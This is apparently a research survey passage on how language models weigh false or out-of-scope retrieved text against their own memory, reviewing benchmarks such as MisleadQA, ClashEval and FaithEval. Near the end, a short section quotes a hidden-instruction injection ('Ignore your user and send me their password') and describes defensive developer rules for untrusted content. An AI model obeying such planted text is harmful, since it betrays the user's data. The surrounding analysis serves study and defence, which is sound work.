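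Suppose the answer key lists McEveety as the director of *Amy*, and the context is an accurate page about Kapadia's documentary of the same name. The evaluator would label the page a false context and mark a model that follows it as gullible. If the model also answers "Kapadia" from memory, the evaluator would put the question in the cell where neither source is right, though both are right about the documentary. Errors like this affect closed-book accuracy as well as $\text{Acc}_t$ and $\text{Acc}_f$.

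Huang and colleagues had a language model add details to such questions, and they expanded the answer key to include synonyms. Adding a year to the question about *Amy* would make the page about the wrong film an out-of-scope context, which a careful reader could recognise.

### MisleadQA: true text about the wrong thing

How much does out-of-scope text mislead models compared with false text? Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, published in October 2026, tested both on the same questions. Each question asks for a value within a scope $s$, such as a particular state and date. Let $s'$ be another scope that differs from $s$ in one respect, and let $v(\cdot)$ give the correct value for a scope. Every question comes with three short texts, each pairing a scope with a value:

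$$\text{true: } \langle s, v(s)\rangle \qquad \text{out-of-scope: } \langle s', v(s')\rangle \qquad \text{false: } \langle s, v(s')\rangle$$

One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was \$4.25 an hour. The true text gives this rate. The out-of-scope text correctly gives the rate on 1 January 1998 as \$5.15, while the false text gives \$5.15 as the 1997 rate. Both misleading texts therefore support the same wrong answer. The model chooses from \$4.25, \$5.15, two other wrong values and "Insufficient information". It gets no instructions on how to use the text.

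The main set has 959 questions. Of these, 400 concern state minimum wages, 367 come from a collection of natural questions whose answers vary with time or place, and 192 concern things that share a name, like the two Adams Townships. Two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, screened the candidate questions, and a person decided which flagged ones to keep. The models flagged none of the minimum-wage questions but 168 of 400 candidates from the natural collection, which suggests that the scope of an ordinary question is hard to pin down. In a later human audit, 149 of 150 sampled questions passed. The other failed because it was unclear whether Jamie Elliott and James Harry Elliott were the same person.

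Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen3, plus Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. The results below cover questions that each model answered correctly without any text, averaged over the six models. (The rows that include a true text also require a correct answer with that text alone, which removes less than 1% of the questions.)

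| Text supplied | Right answer | Planted wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope alone | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| False alone | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| True and out-of-scope, both orders | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| True and false, both orders | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| True first, then false | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| False first, then true | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

The models answered correctly more than three times as often with out-of-scope text as with false text. If a test set labelled both kinds "false" and contained equal amounts of each, the models would score about 37% on these questions, which doesn't reflect their accuracy on either kind. Test sets need to separate the two, or at least state the proportion of each.

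Much of the 29.3% comes from one model, OLMo-2-13B, which chose the planted answer 72.8% of the time with out-of-scope text, compared with 16.4% to 26.1% for the others. Out-of-scope text also misled the models far more often on the shared-name questions (73.6%) than on the natural questions about place (7.6%). In a supplement of 25 questions about other conditions, such as a film's release date on download or on disc, false text again misled the models more than out-of-scope text.

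Some of the answers that models "knew" must have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice. When Wang and colleagues rearranged the options for a sample of 200 questions, only 62% of the initially correct answers stayed correct in all three orders. For these answers, out-of-scope text led models to the planted answer 18.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% in the full sample. False text did so 55.3% of the time, compared with 71.1%. With OLMo excluded and results averaged over the three orders, the rates were 9.5% for out-of-scope text and 56.3% for false text. Out-of-scope text therefore seems to be only a modest problem for facts a model knows well, while false text remains a large one.

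Adding the true text almost eliminated the errors from out-of-scope text. This makes sense because the two texts don't contradict each other and only one matches the scope of the question. The true and false texts, however, are identical except for the answer, so the model has to use its memory to tell which is right. The order of the texts often swayed it instead. The first text had the advantage, but the texts came after the question, so the first was also closer to it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, a retrieval system that ranks a false passage above a true one could lose much of the benefit of finding the true one.

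### Recognising text that does not apply

Models may make errors with out-of-scope text because they fail to notice the mismatch. In separate requests covering 200 questions, Wang and colleagues asked each model whether a text applied to the question, regardless of whether it was true. The models correctly judged that all of the true texts and 96.0% of the false ones applied, but they recognised only 62.4% of the out-of-scope texts as not applicable, even though each of those texts stated its scope. Gemma-3-12B recognised 194 of the 200 out-of-scope texts, and Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 65.

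On questions they had answered correctly from memory, the models chose the planted answer 66.1% of the time when they judged the out-of-scope text applicable, and still chose it 20.3% of the time when they judged it not applicable. OLMo again raises the second figure, which is about 12% for the other five models. Each judgement came from a separate request, so a model that spotted the mismatch when asked may not have noticed it while answering.

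Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable text was missing or contradictory. When the models saw only out-of-scope text, the share of planted answers fell from 29.3% to 15.1%, but abstention rose from 12.2% to 77.9% and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. When they saw true and false text together, abstention rose from 1.7% to 44.5% and correct answers fell from 77.1% to 42.3%.

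The models were mostly doing as instructed, and whether they should be allowed to correct a text from memory is a separate dispute. But they could already answer these questions, so the instruction eliminated many more right answers than wrong ones. When the models were given only the true text, the instruction also lowered accuracy over all 959 questions from 98.7% to 91.3%. An evaluator who looked only at how often text misled the models would count the instruction as an improvement, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining answers together.

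These results may not carry over to deployed systems. Each text was a single claim with its scope spelled out. In a real document, the year may appear only once, several pages before the relevant figure, so out-of-scope text could well mislead models more often. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and made every model answer with a single letter. They did not test larger proprietary models or models that reason before answering, either of which might notice a wrong date or county that these models missed.

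## Whether a model should override its text

Models in the MisleadQA tests gave far fewer right answers when they were instructed not to correct a text from outside knowledge. A large body of research aims for this same behavior, called *context-faithfulness*, in which a model answers as the context does, whether or not the context is true. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over documents, uses a strict version, in which a step in a model's reasoning is faithful only if the supplied documents directly support or logically imply every claim in it.

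If the only document places Mayor Daley in Philadelphia, the answer "Chicago" fails by that standard but is the only one that passes by the standard of Huang and colleagues. The two standards disagree when the text is false and the model could have corrected it. They agree whenever the text is right, since a model that ignores a correct passage in favour of a wrong memory fails both.

### The case for following the text

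People usually want context-faithfulness because a model's memory is often wrong or out of date, and the model may rely on it anyway. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed two remedies that need no training. One is to show the model worked examples in which the text contains a false fact and the answer follows it. The other is to present the text as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. The Daley question would become "In the narrator's opinion, which city did Richard Daley lead for 21 years?" Zhou and colleagues reason that the model can't answer a question about a narrator's opinion from memory alone, so it has to read the text.

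The opinion prompt also changes the question from what is true about Daley to what the narrator says. "Philadelphia" is the wrong answer to the first question but the right answer to the second, so a model that gives it has not been misled by the text. Much of the dispute over context-faithfulness depends on which of these two questions the user is asking.

FaithEval (Ming et al., 2024) is a common test of adherence. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, uses all 4,992 of its question-context pairs, which are of three kinds. In the first, the text lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In the second, documents contradict each other, and the model should report the conflict. In the third, the text contradicts common knowledge, and the model should still answer from the text. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often fail on the third kind by answering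 with what is generally true.

*Thomson* (2026) tests models for legal work using only the 3,900 FaithEval questions with missing or contradictory information. In one, the text gives the number of people who drove to work alone in 2009 but has carpooling figures only for 2015. When asked which group was larger in 2009, the model should answer "unknown". A lawyer would want the same from a model reading an incomplete case file, because the model is unlikely to have the missing facts in its memory. It is much less obvious that a lawyer would want the model to repeat a false statement from the text.

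Researchers test models on false text mainly because, when the text and the model's memory agree, an evaluator can't tell which one produced the answer. But researchers also train models on such text, and then following the false text becomes the goal rather than a way to measure the model. *Context-DPO* (2024) shows a model pairs of responses to a counterfactual text and trains it to prefer the one that follows the text. It labels the other response, which follows the real facts, "stubborn". In the Daley case, this training would push the model away from "Chicago".

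### Silencing memory

Pengcheng Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, went further and switched off part of the model's memory. They worked on the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that researchers believe store most of its facts. A layer $l$ turns its input $x$ into an output through two matrices, $K^l$, which detects patterns, and $V^l$, which supplies the content associated with them. ParamMute multiplies the detected patterns by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

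$$\text{FFN}^l(x) = \left(\lambda \, \sigma(K^l x)\right)^{\top} V^l$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that sets how strongly each pattern registers. The layer works as usual when $\lambda = 1$ and contributes nothing when $\lambda = 0$. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B's layers on answers that agreed with the retrieved text and answers that contradicted it. They set $\lambda$ to 0 in the eight layers that were most over-active in the contradictory answers. They then trained the model to assign the right answer a higher probability with the text than without it.

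They tested the result on two different kinds of conflict between text and memory. Their own benchmark, CoFaithfulQA, pairs accurate text with questions on which the model's usual answer is wrong. Averaged over its six parts, the share of answers matching the text rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and the share matching the wrong memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. Both sides of the dispute should welcome this, because the text was accurate. The other benchmark, ConFiQA, uses counterfactual text. On its simplest questions, answers matching the text rose from 26.2% to 81.2%, and answers from memory fell from 38.5% to 3.7%. Anyone who wants the model to resist false text would consider this a large loss.

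The researchers built CoFaithfulQA because they thought synthetic falsehoods often fail to reflect the conflicts in real applications. They justify switching off the model's memory by pointing to cases where the text is accurate. But switching off memory has the same effect when the text is false, so a model that accepts more corrections from the text also accepts more of its errors.

Silencing ten layers instead of eight also sharply reduced the model's use of the text, so some of what these layers do is probably needed for reading. This fits an objection from Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) in *FaithfulRAG*. They also want answers that follow the text, but they argue that suppressing memory makes models misread it. On questions where the text contradicted the model's memory, they counted errors from keeping to memory and errors from taking the wrong thing from the text.

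| Method | MuSiQue: kept to memory | MuSiQue: misread text | SQuAD: kept to memory | SQuAD: misread text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompts that stress the text | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Word choice adjusted to favour the text | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

Prompting cut the combined rate of the two kinds of error from 18.8% to 15.4% on MuSiQue but barely changed it on SQuAD. Adjusting the model's choice of words as it wrote raised the combined rate on both datasets. Counting only answers from memory would not have shown this increase.

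FaithfulRAG instead uses the model's memory to help it read the document. The model lists what it would need to know to answer the question, writes a short passage from memory and extracts the facts from it. The system uses these facts to find the most relevant parts of the document. The model then drafts an answer from those parts and brings in more of the document if it judges the draft unreliable or incomplete. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 79.8% on FaithEval and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. Accuracy on these tests still means agreement with the text. Without any text, the same model scored 7.6% on FaithEval, presumably because the answer key follows the altered passages.

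### The argument for overriding

Huang and colleagues don't set out their case for overriding as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises.

1. The user wants the true answer.
2. The text is evidence about that answer and not an authority that settles it.
3. The model sometimes knows better than the text.
4. The model can tell when it knows better often enough for overriding to pay.

The argument for overriding the text is strongest when a page repeats a common misconception, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. A user who asks how much of the brain people use wants the truth, the page has no special authority, and a strong model has probably read many corrections, so repeating the claim would clearly be a failure.

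When a question is about what a text says, a model should answer from the text, even if the text is false. In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 presidential election. A student who supplies a chapter and asks who won wants "Lindbergh", even though Franklin Roosevelt won the real election. Similarly, if a reading test uses a 1990 passage that lists nine planets and asks how many the author lists, the correct answer is nine, although Pluto is no longer classified as a planet.

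A defender of overriding can reply that "Lindbergh" and "nine" are the true answers to questions about the text, so the premise that users want the truth still holds. I think this reply works, in the sense that one can answer these questions properly without valuing falsehood.

The model still has to determine which kind of question it is answering, and this is often unclear when the prompt contains only a passage and a question.

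The same confusion affects models that grade other models' answers. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a question about whether people can treat a toothache at home. The supplied text recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The answer key was simply "Yes", and the response agreed that home treatment works, repeating the text's remedies. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked the response incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its task was to compare the response with the key. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90.

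The text of a company's private policy can be more than evidence, because it can determine the correct answer. If the staff handbook grants 25 days of leave, the answer is 25, whatever the model knows about typical leave policies. But only the policy in force has this authority, and an old copy of the handbook is only evidence of what that policy is. If an employee asks instead what leave the law guarantees, the handbook could be wrong.

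A model doesn't know better than its text about a fact that changed after training, although it may appear to. Its memory of a former office-holder can be strong, and nothing in that memory shows that the person has left. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, give the example of a model that remembers Donald Trump as president and reads a text naming Joe Biden. They count "Trump" as the error. By the time the paper appeared at ICLR in 2025, Trump was president again and the text was outdated. Always trusting the text would have been unsafe here, and so would always trusting memory, but a date on the text would have helped.

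### How often is often enough?

The premise that a model can tell when it knows better is the hardest to assess, partly because "often enough" depends on how common false text is. Let $f$ be the share of contexts that are false. Suppose that allowing a model to override raises its accuracy given false contexts by $g$ points and lowers its accuracy given true contexts by $h$ points. Overall accuracy then changes by $fg - (1-f)h$, which is positive when

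$$f > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

Results from Huang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the threshold. They compared plain prompting with a prompt that warned GPT-4o mini that the context might be wrong and told it to use its own judgement. Averaged over their six test sets, the warning lowered $\text{Acc}_t$ from 93.3% to 91.6% and raised $\text{Acc}_f$ from 10.1% to 46.2%. With $h$ = 1.7 and $g$ = 36.1, the warning improves overall accuracy once more than about 4.5% of contexts are false.

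That threshold is low, but it could easily be higher in practice. Real documents are messier than the true contexts in these tests, so a model might reject more of them. If the loss were five points instead of 1.7, the threshold would be about 12%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, whereas a hospital might much prefer an error it can trace to a document over one from the model's memory.

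Consistency is not a reliable sign that a model's answer is more accurate than the text, either. To build CoFaithfulQA, Pengcheng Huang and colleagues kept only questions to which the model gave the same answer at least half the time. The model's usual answer to these questions conflicted with accurate text in 12% of cases on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 70% on NewsQA, whose questions come from news articles.

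### Checking an answer that departs from its source

Perhaps the best objection to overriding is that it makes answers harder to check. If a model always follows its documents, a user who doubts an answer can open the document and look, and when the answer is wrong, the operator knows which page to fix. When the model answers from memory, there is no such page to check or fix. The user can see only that the document doesn't support the answer, and can't easily tell whether the model corrected a mistake or ignored a good source.

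The natural reply is that the model can report the conflict. It could answer that the document places Daley in Philadelphia but that, to its knowledge, he was mayor of Chicago for 21 years, and suggest that the user check. The user then gets the answer that is probably true and can still see what came from the document. FaithEval already requires models to report conflicts between two documents, so supporters of adherence have little reason to object to reporting conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

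A model that reports conflicts between its text and its own knowledge still has to choose an answer in some cases. A program that fills in a database field needs one value, and users who see a warning on every answer will soon stop reading the warnings. A model also has to notice a conflict before it can report one. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models two passages that disagreed and a set of possible responses, of which the correct one acknowledged both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was far-fetched. Choosing the correct response from a set is easier than spotting a conflict unprompted.

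When a question is about the world, telling the user that the text is wrong and correcting it seems better than silently following the text or silently overriding it. The model should follow the text when the question is about the text, or when the text itself settles the matter. An operator can often specify in advance which kind of question the model will face, so it matters a great deal whether models follow such instructions.

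### Whether models follow the instruction they get

*Task Matters* tests this directly. Its revised version covers five small open models and GPT-5.2. The researchers first found claims that each model endorsed consistently across differently worded prompts. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the claim, one that contradicted it plausibly, or one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

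One experiment kept the claims fixed and changed the task. When models had to copy a sentence from the passage, which requires almost no knowledge, contradictions with their beliefs did little harm, and some models did slightly better with the implausible passages. When they had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2 drew on its memory despite the instruction not to, and had the largest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and implausible passages.

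Models had even more trouble with the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and use only their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones. Making the wording stronger or weaker changed the models' overall scores but not this pattern.

The fall from 89.2% to 33.7% measures how often GPT-5.2 gave the answer it believed beforehand, not how often it was factually right. The questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, and the plausible contradictions were real passages supporting another of those answers. GPT-5.2 may therefore have moved from one defensible answer to another. The result still shows that it often failed to set a passage aside when asked to, which is a problem for anyone hoping to control the balance with a prompt.

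Repeating the contradictory passage several times made models follow it more on tasks where they were supposed to. On tasks where they were supposed to use memory, repetition did less damage than adding explanations of why the model's belief was wrong, which pulled the model further from its own knowledge. A single setting that makes a model "use the text more" will therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others.

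### Pushing models in one direction

Bi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they measured how methods designed to make models more truthful affect context-faithfulness. Some of these methods edit the model's internal signals, and others compare two sets of word probabilities and favour words that are more probable in the better-informed set. All of them try to get the model to state facts it has already learned rather than teach it new ones.

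One test of Llama 2-Chat's context-faithfulness used altered facts and questions that required several steps of reasoning. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of *WWE Velocity*, a wrestling programme, is a citizen. The text states that Stan Lee created the show and that the official language of the United States is German. Worked examples show the model that it should accept such edits, so the expected answer is "German".

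The TruthX method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one measure of TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 54.2%. But when the model reasoned step by step about the altered facts, TruthX cut its accuracy from 82.5% to 26.5%, a fall of 56 points, or 67.9% of the original score. This is the largest decrease in the main results, though the abstract gives the largest as 69.7%. The other methods lowered the same model's accuracy on this task by 17 to 22 points, and their gains in truthfulness were smaller and less consistent.

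How bad this is depends on the purpose of the text. A model that rejects the claim that Americans officially speak German shows the resistance that Huang and colleagues want. But the worked examples had made the rules clear, and a model that can't accept a stated premise will handle fiction, hypotheticals and genuine updates poorly. The test can't distinguish healthy scepticism from an inability to take in new information. Llama 2 is also an old model, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

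*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (October 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour changes when an evaluator removes the key information from its text. It covers 39 models from seven families, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Most answered too readily. Llama-3.3-70B abstained on only 7.7% of the questions whose text contained the answer, but it answered 32.6% of those whose text did not.

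Reasoning had no consistent effect. Turning it on roughly doubled the rate of unsupported answers for Qwen3.6-27B, from 27.9% to 56.6%, but roughly halved it for Qwen3.5-9B, from 32.1% to 17.3%. Qwen3.5-9B had the best overall result. For 64.4% of the pairs, it answered correctly with the full text and abstained without it. It scored 79.9% on pairs built from original texts and 48.2% on their counterfactual versions, where the correct answer was the altered one.

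Some of the unsupported answers were right, and the test counts these as "leakage" from memory. That label seems harsh, because a user with a question about the world would rather have a right answer than an abstention. The label makes more sense if the test measures obedience, since the models had to answer strictly from the text. The other unsupported answers were wrong, which is a failure under any view of faithfulness.

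Training the models on more examples of answering made them answer without support more often, and training them on more examples of abstaining made them abstain even when the text was sufficient. If the two kinds of examples came from different datasets, the models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the text contained the answer.

### Hidden instructions and user pressure

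Overriding a false claim is different from refusing an instruction hidden in a text. A web page might contain the instruction "Ignore your user and send me their password". This is neither true nor false, and the model should refuse it even if the rest of the page is accurate. But Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that training a model to follow its context blindly could make such attacks easier.

Resisting a user's pressure is different from overriding a supplied text. A user who insists, without offering a source, that Daley ran Philadelphia has added no evidence beyond their own confidence, and a model that gives in is trying to please them. If the user pastes in a document, the model has evidence to weigh.

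Developers' published rules are clearest about instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, treated quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default. A model should take any instructions inside them as information rather than orders. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes the same approach to instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs. These rules do not settle when a model should believe a document's factual claims, so a model could follow them perfectly and still tell its user that Daley was mayor of Philadelphia because a document said so.

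## What models do when the context is true and when it is false

Language models mostly follow the text they are given unless they are told to be suspicious of it. In 2024 Huang and colleagues measured this tendency using a plain prompt that contained an instruction to use the context, three worked examples to show the answer format, the context and the question.

### Plain prompting in 2024

Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy with true contexts, with false contexts and closed-book, in that order. FreshQA is a collection of questions whose answers go out of date at different speeds.

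| Test set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 94.9 / 12.5 / 84.1 | 96.0 / 12.5 / 80.7 | 89.8 / 9.7 / 76.7 |
| FreshQA | 93.7 / 5.7 / 63.3 | 96.3 / 2.3 / 53.0 | 91.3 / 2.7 / 32.7 |
| ClashEval | 84.7 / 24.7 / 39.0 | 85.3 / 12.0 / 20.0 | 88.0 / 10.7 / 19.3 |
| TriviaQA | 96.0 / 23.3 / 90.7 | 96.0 / 12.3 / 81.7 | 96.0 / 12.0 / 69.7 |
| PopQA | 97.3 / 12.3 / 81.0 | 97.7 / 11.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 14.3 / 43.0 |
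| Natural Questions | 88.7 / 12.7 / 66.7 | 88.7 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 87.3 / 12.0 / 42.7 |
| Average | 92.6 / 15.2 / 70.8 | 93.3 / 10.1 / 59.0 | 91.8 / 10.2 / 47.4 |

$\text{Acc}_t$ was between about 85% and 98% everywhere, and $\text{Acc}_f$ was between about 2% and 25%. GPT-4o's closed-book accuracy was 23 points higher than Llama-3-8B's, but its SF was only three points higher, at 53.9% against 51.0%. The extra knowledge added little because, when the text was false, both models answered incorrectly on about four-fifths or more of the questions they could answer without it. Dividing $\text{Acc}_f$ by closed-book accuracy gives the largest share of its known answers that a model can have kept under false text, which was 21% for GPT-4o, 17% for GPT-4o mini and 22% for Llama-3-8B.

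This is also why the two stronger models would have scored higher by ignoring every document, while Llama-3-8B, which was less accurate without documents, scored slightly higher with them.

It doesn't follow that retrieval harms strong models in ordinary use, because half the contexts in this test were false. If a share $f$ of contexts is false, a model with plain prompting answers $(1-f)\,\text{Acc}_t + f\,\text{Acc}_f$ of the questions correctly. That is worse than its closed-book accuracy $k$ when

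$$f > \frac{\text{Acc}_t - k}{\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_f}.$$

Based on the averages above, the documents lower GPT-4o's accuracy when more than 28% of them are false. The threshold is 41% for GPT-4o mini and 54% for Llama-3-8B. It also depends heavily on the questions. For GPT-4o, it is 7% on TriviaQA, where the model answers nearly every question correctly without documents, and 76% on ClashEval, where it answers far fewer correctly.

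When the text was false, all three models did worst on FreshQA. Following the text may be partly reasonable here, since a page is likely to be more up to date than a model's training data. But GPT-4o answered 63.3% of these questions correctly without the text, and it kept at most one in eleven of those correct answers when given false text.

### ClashEval: errors of different sizes

Most of these test sets don't measure how wrong their false contexts are. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. They had GPT-4o write just under 1,300 questions from real pages in six domains, then replaced the answer on each page with a series of wrong values.

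| Domain | Questions | Wrong values | GPT-4o, no page | GPT-4o, correct page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | 0.1 to 10 times the true value, in ten steps | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| News | 238 | Same | 8.8% | 97.1% |
| Olympic records | 191 | Same | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| Years | 200 | Ten shifts, up to a century either way | 54.0% | 99.0% |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant, comical | 44.5% | 99.0% |
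| Locations | 200 | Slight, significant, comical | 57.5% | 92.5% |

For example, a slight change turns "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", a significant one turns it into the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle", and a comical one turns it into "Blob Lawnface". The news questions came from Associated Press stories of March 2024, which the models were very unlikely to have seen in training, so these questions mainly test whether a model accepts text about things it doesn't know.

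One of the drug questions is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct page. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered page, but answered 20 mg when the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The model therefore rejected some of the false doses even though its own answer was wrong.

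The main results separate questions where only memory was right from questions where only the text was right. "Neither" means the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Took text | Neither | Only text right: took text | Kept memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
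| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

The models differed much more in how often they rejected false text than in how often they accepted true text. When only the text was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both gave the text's answer in about 90% of cases. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o gave the text's false answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. This suggests that a model can get better at rejecting false text without rejecting more true text.

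The disturbance adaptation rate of Yu and colleagues is the average of the shares of correct answers in the two conditions. It is 74.3% for Claude Opus, 61.5% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Llama-3-8B. A model that always followed the supplied text would also get 50%. Wu and colleagues call this average "accuracy". They also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These figures are half the rates in the table because Wu and colleagues divide the errors by the total number of questions in both conditions.

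A later paper, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), found something similar for GPT-4o. When all the retrieved passages were false, GPT-4o gave up correct knowledge in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 did so in 56.3%. Both models also did this more often when just one passage in three was false.

### Size of the error, confidence and wording

Models accepted an altered value less often the further it was from the original. For changes of the same size, Claude Opus followed the altered text 30% less often than GPT-4o. The resistance to absurd errors is encouraging, but models accepted small errors most often, and a user is less likely to notice a slightly wrong dose than one that is ten times too high.

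Models also followed the text less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its closed-book answer, which they could obtain for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. They plotted this against the share of answers that followed the text and fitted a line in each domain. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a completely confident model would follow the text only 10 to 45 percentage points less often than one with no confidence at all.

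The certainty of a model's memory may have even less effect in other settings. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage 97% to 100% of the time when their memory was uncertain and 94% to 99% of the time when it was certain.

Models behave this way partly because the usual prompt tells them to use the text. Wu and colleagues tried a strict prompt that forbade outside knowledge and a loose one that asked for "reasonable judgment". With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the text less often, and whether it did depended more on its confidence.

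Adding documents helped GPT-4o more than Claude Opus. After the researchers added four similar pages, GPT-4o accepted false text less often when its memory was right (38.3%, down from 58.2%) and accepted true text nearly as often as before (86.8%, down from 90.3%). Claude Opus accepted false text only a little less often (23.7%, down from 28.7%), and it also accepted true text less often (77.8%, down from 90.1%). Claude Opus had scored higher with one page, but with five the two models were almost level at about 70%, averaged across questions with true text and questions with false text.

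ClashEval's pages contain far more errors than ordinary pages, so the rates it reports don't describe everyday use. Some of the answer key also looks wrong. One of the paper's examples gives the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres as 49.45 seconds, but the race takes more than twelve minutes. Errors like this probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between Claude Opus and GPT-4o, since both answered the same questions.

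### When neither source is right

ClashEval's main table leaves out questions where memory and text are both wrong. The best response there is usually to abstain, and developers often try to get it by adding a line to the prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 1,000 questions came in equal parts from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one page. The models saw five passages at a time, in four conditions:

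- **Supportive:** all five slots hold a passage with the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three slots hold such a passage, and two hold passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. For a question about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", it replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and left the rest of Lynn's biography unchanged. It could make a clean swap for 532 questions. The models could answer only 12% of these from memory, so in most of the misleading cases neither the passage nor the model's memory was right.

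Setiawan compared five ways of getting the models to abstain. The figures below are averages over the three models and two question sets. The last column covers questions that a model had answered correctly from supportive text under the plain instruction to abstain.

| Method | Answered with misleading text | Answered with supportive text | Abstained despite being able to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
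| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if the text is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Same, after reasoning step by step | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if a confident closed-book answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts a confident closed-book answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

When the answer was missing, the models followed the instruction and answered at most 1% of the time. When the text was misleading, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model and question set. Of these answers, 63% named the planted person or thing and 3% were right.

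Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction gives the wrong criterion for abstaining. The model is told to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information, but the passage about Anne Archer contains plenty. A model that reasons step by step about whether it has enough will correctly conclude that it does, and then give the wrong answer.

The method in the fourth row instead has the model answer once with the passages and once without, and abstain if its closed-book answer is confident and different. This catches false text even when the model's memory is also wrong, as long as the two are wrong in different ways. But a wrong memory also differs from a correct passage, so the method discarded about half the correct answers. It also needs a closed-book answer to compare, and Phi-4-mini declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions when it had no passages.

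The models were far more cautious on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, possibly because HotpotQA questions depend on several facts and a swapped name no longer fits the others. The scoring counts any answer to misleading text as a failure, even a correct one, but correct answers were too rare for this to matter much. A bigger limitation is that Setiawan tested compressed versions of small models and told them to use only the passages. Larger models might do better, especially if they are allowed to use what they know.

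### Models released in 2026

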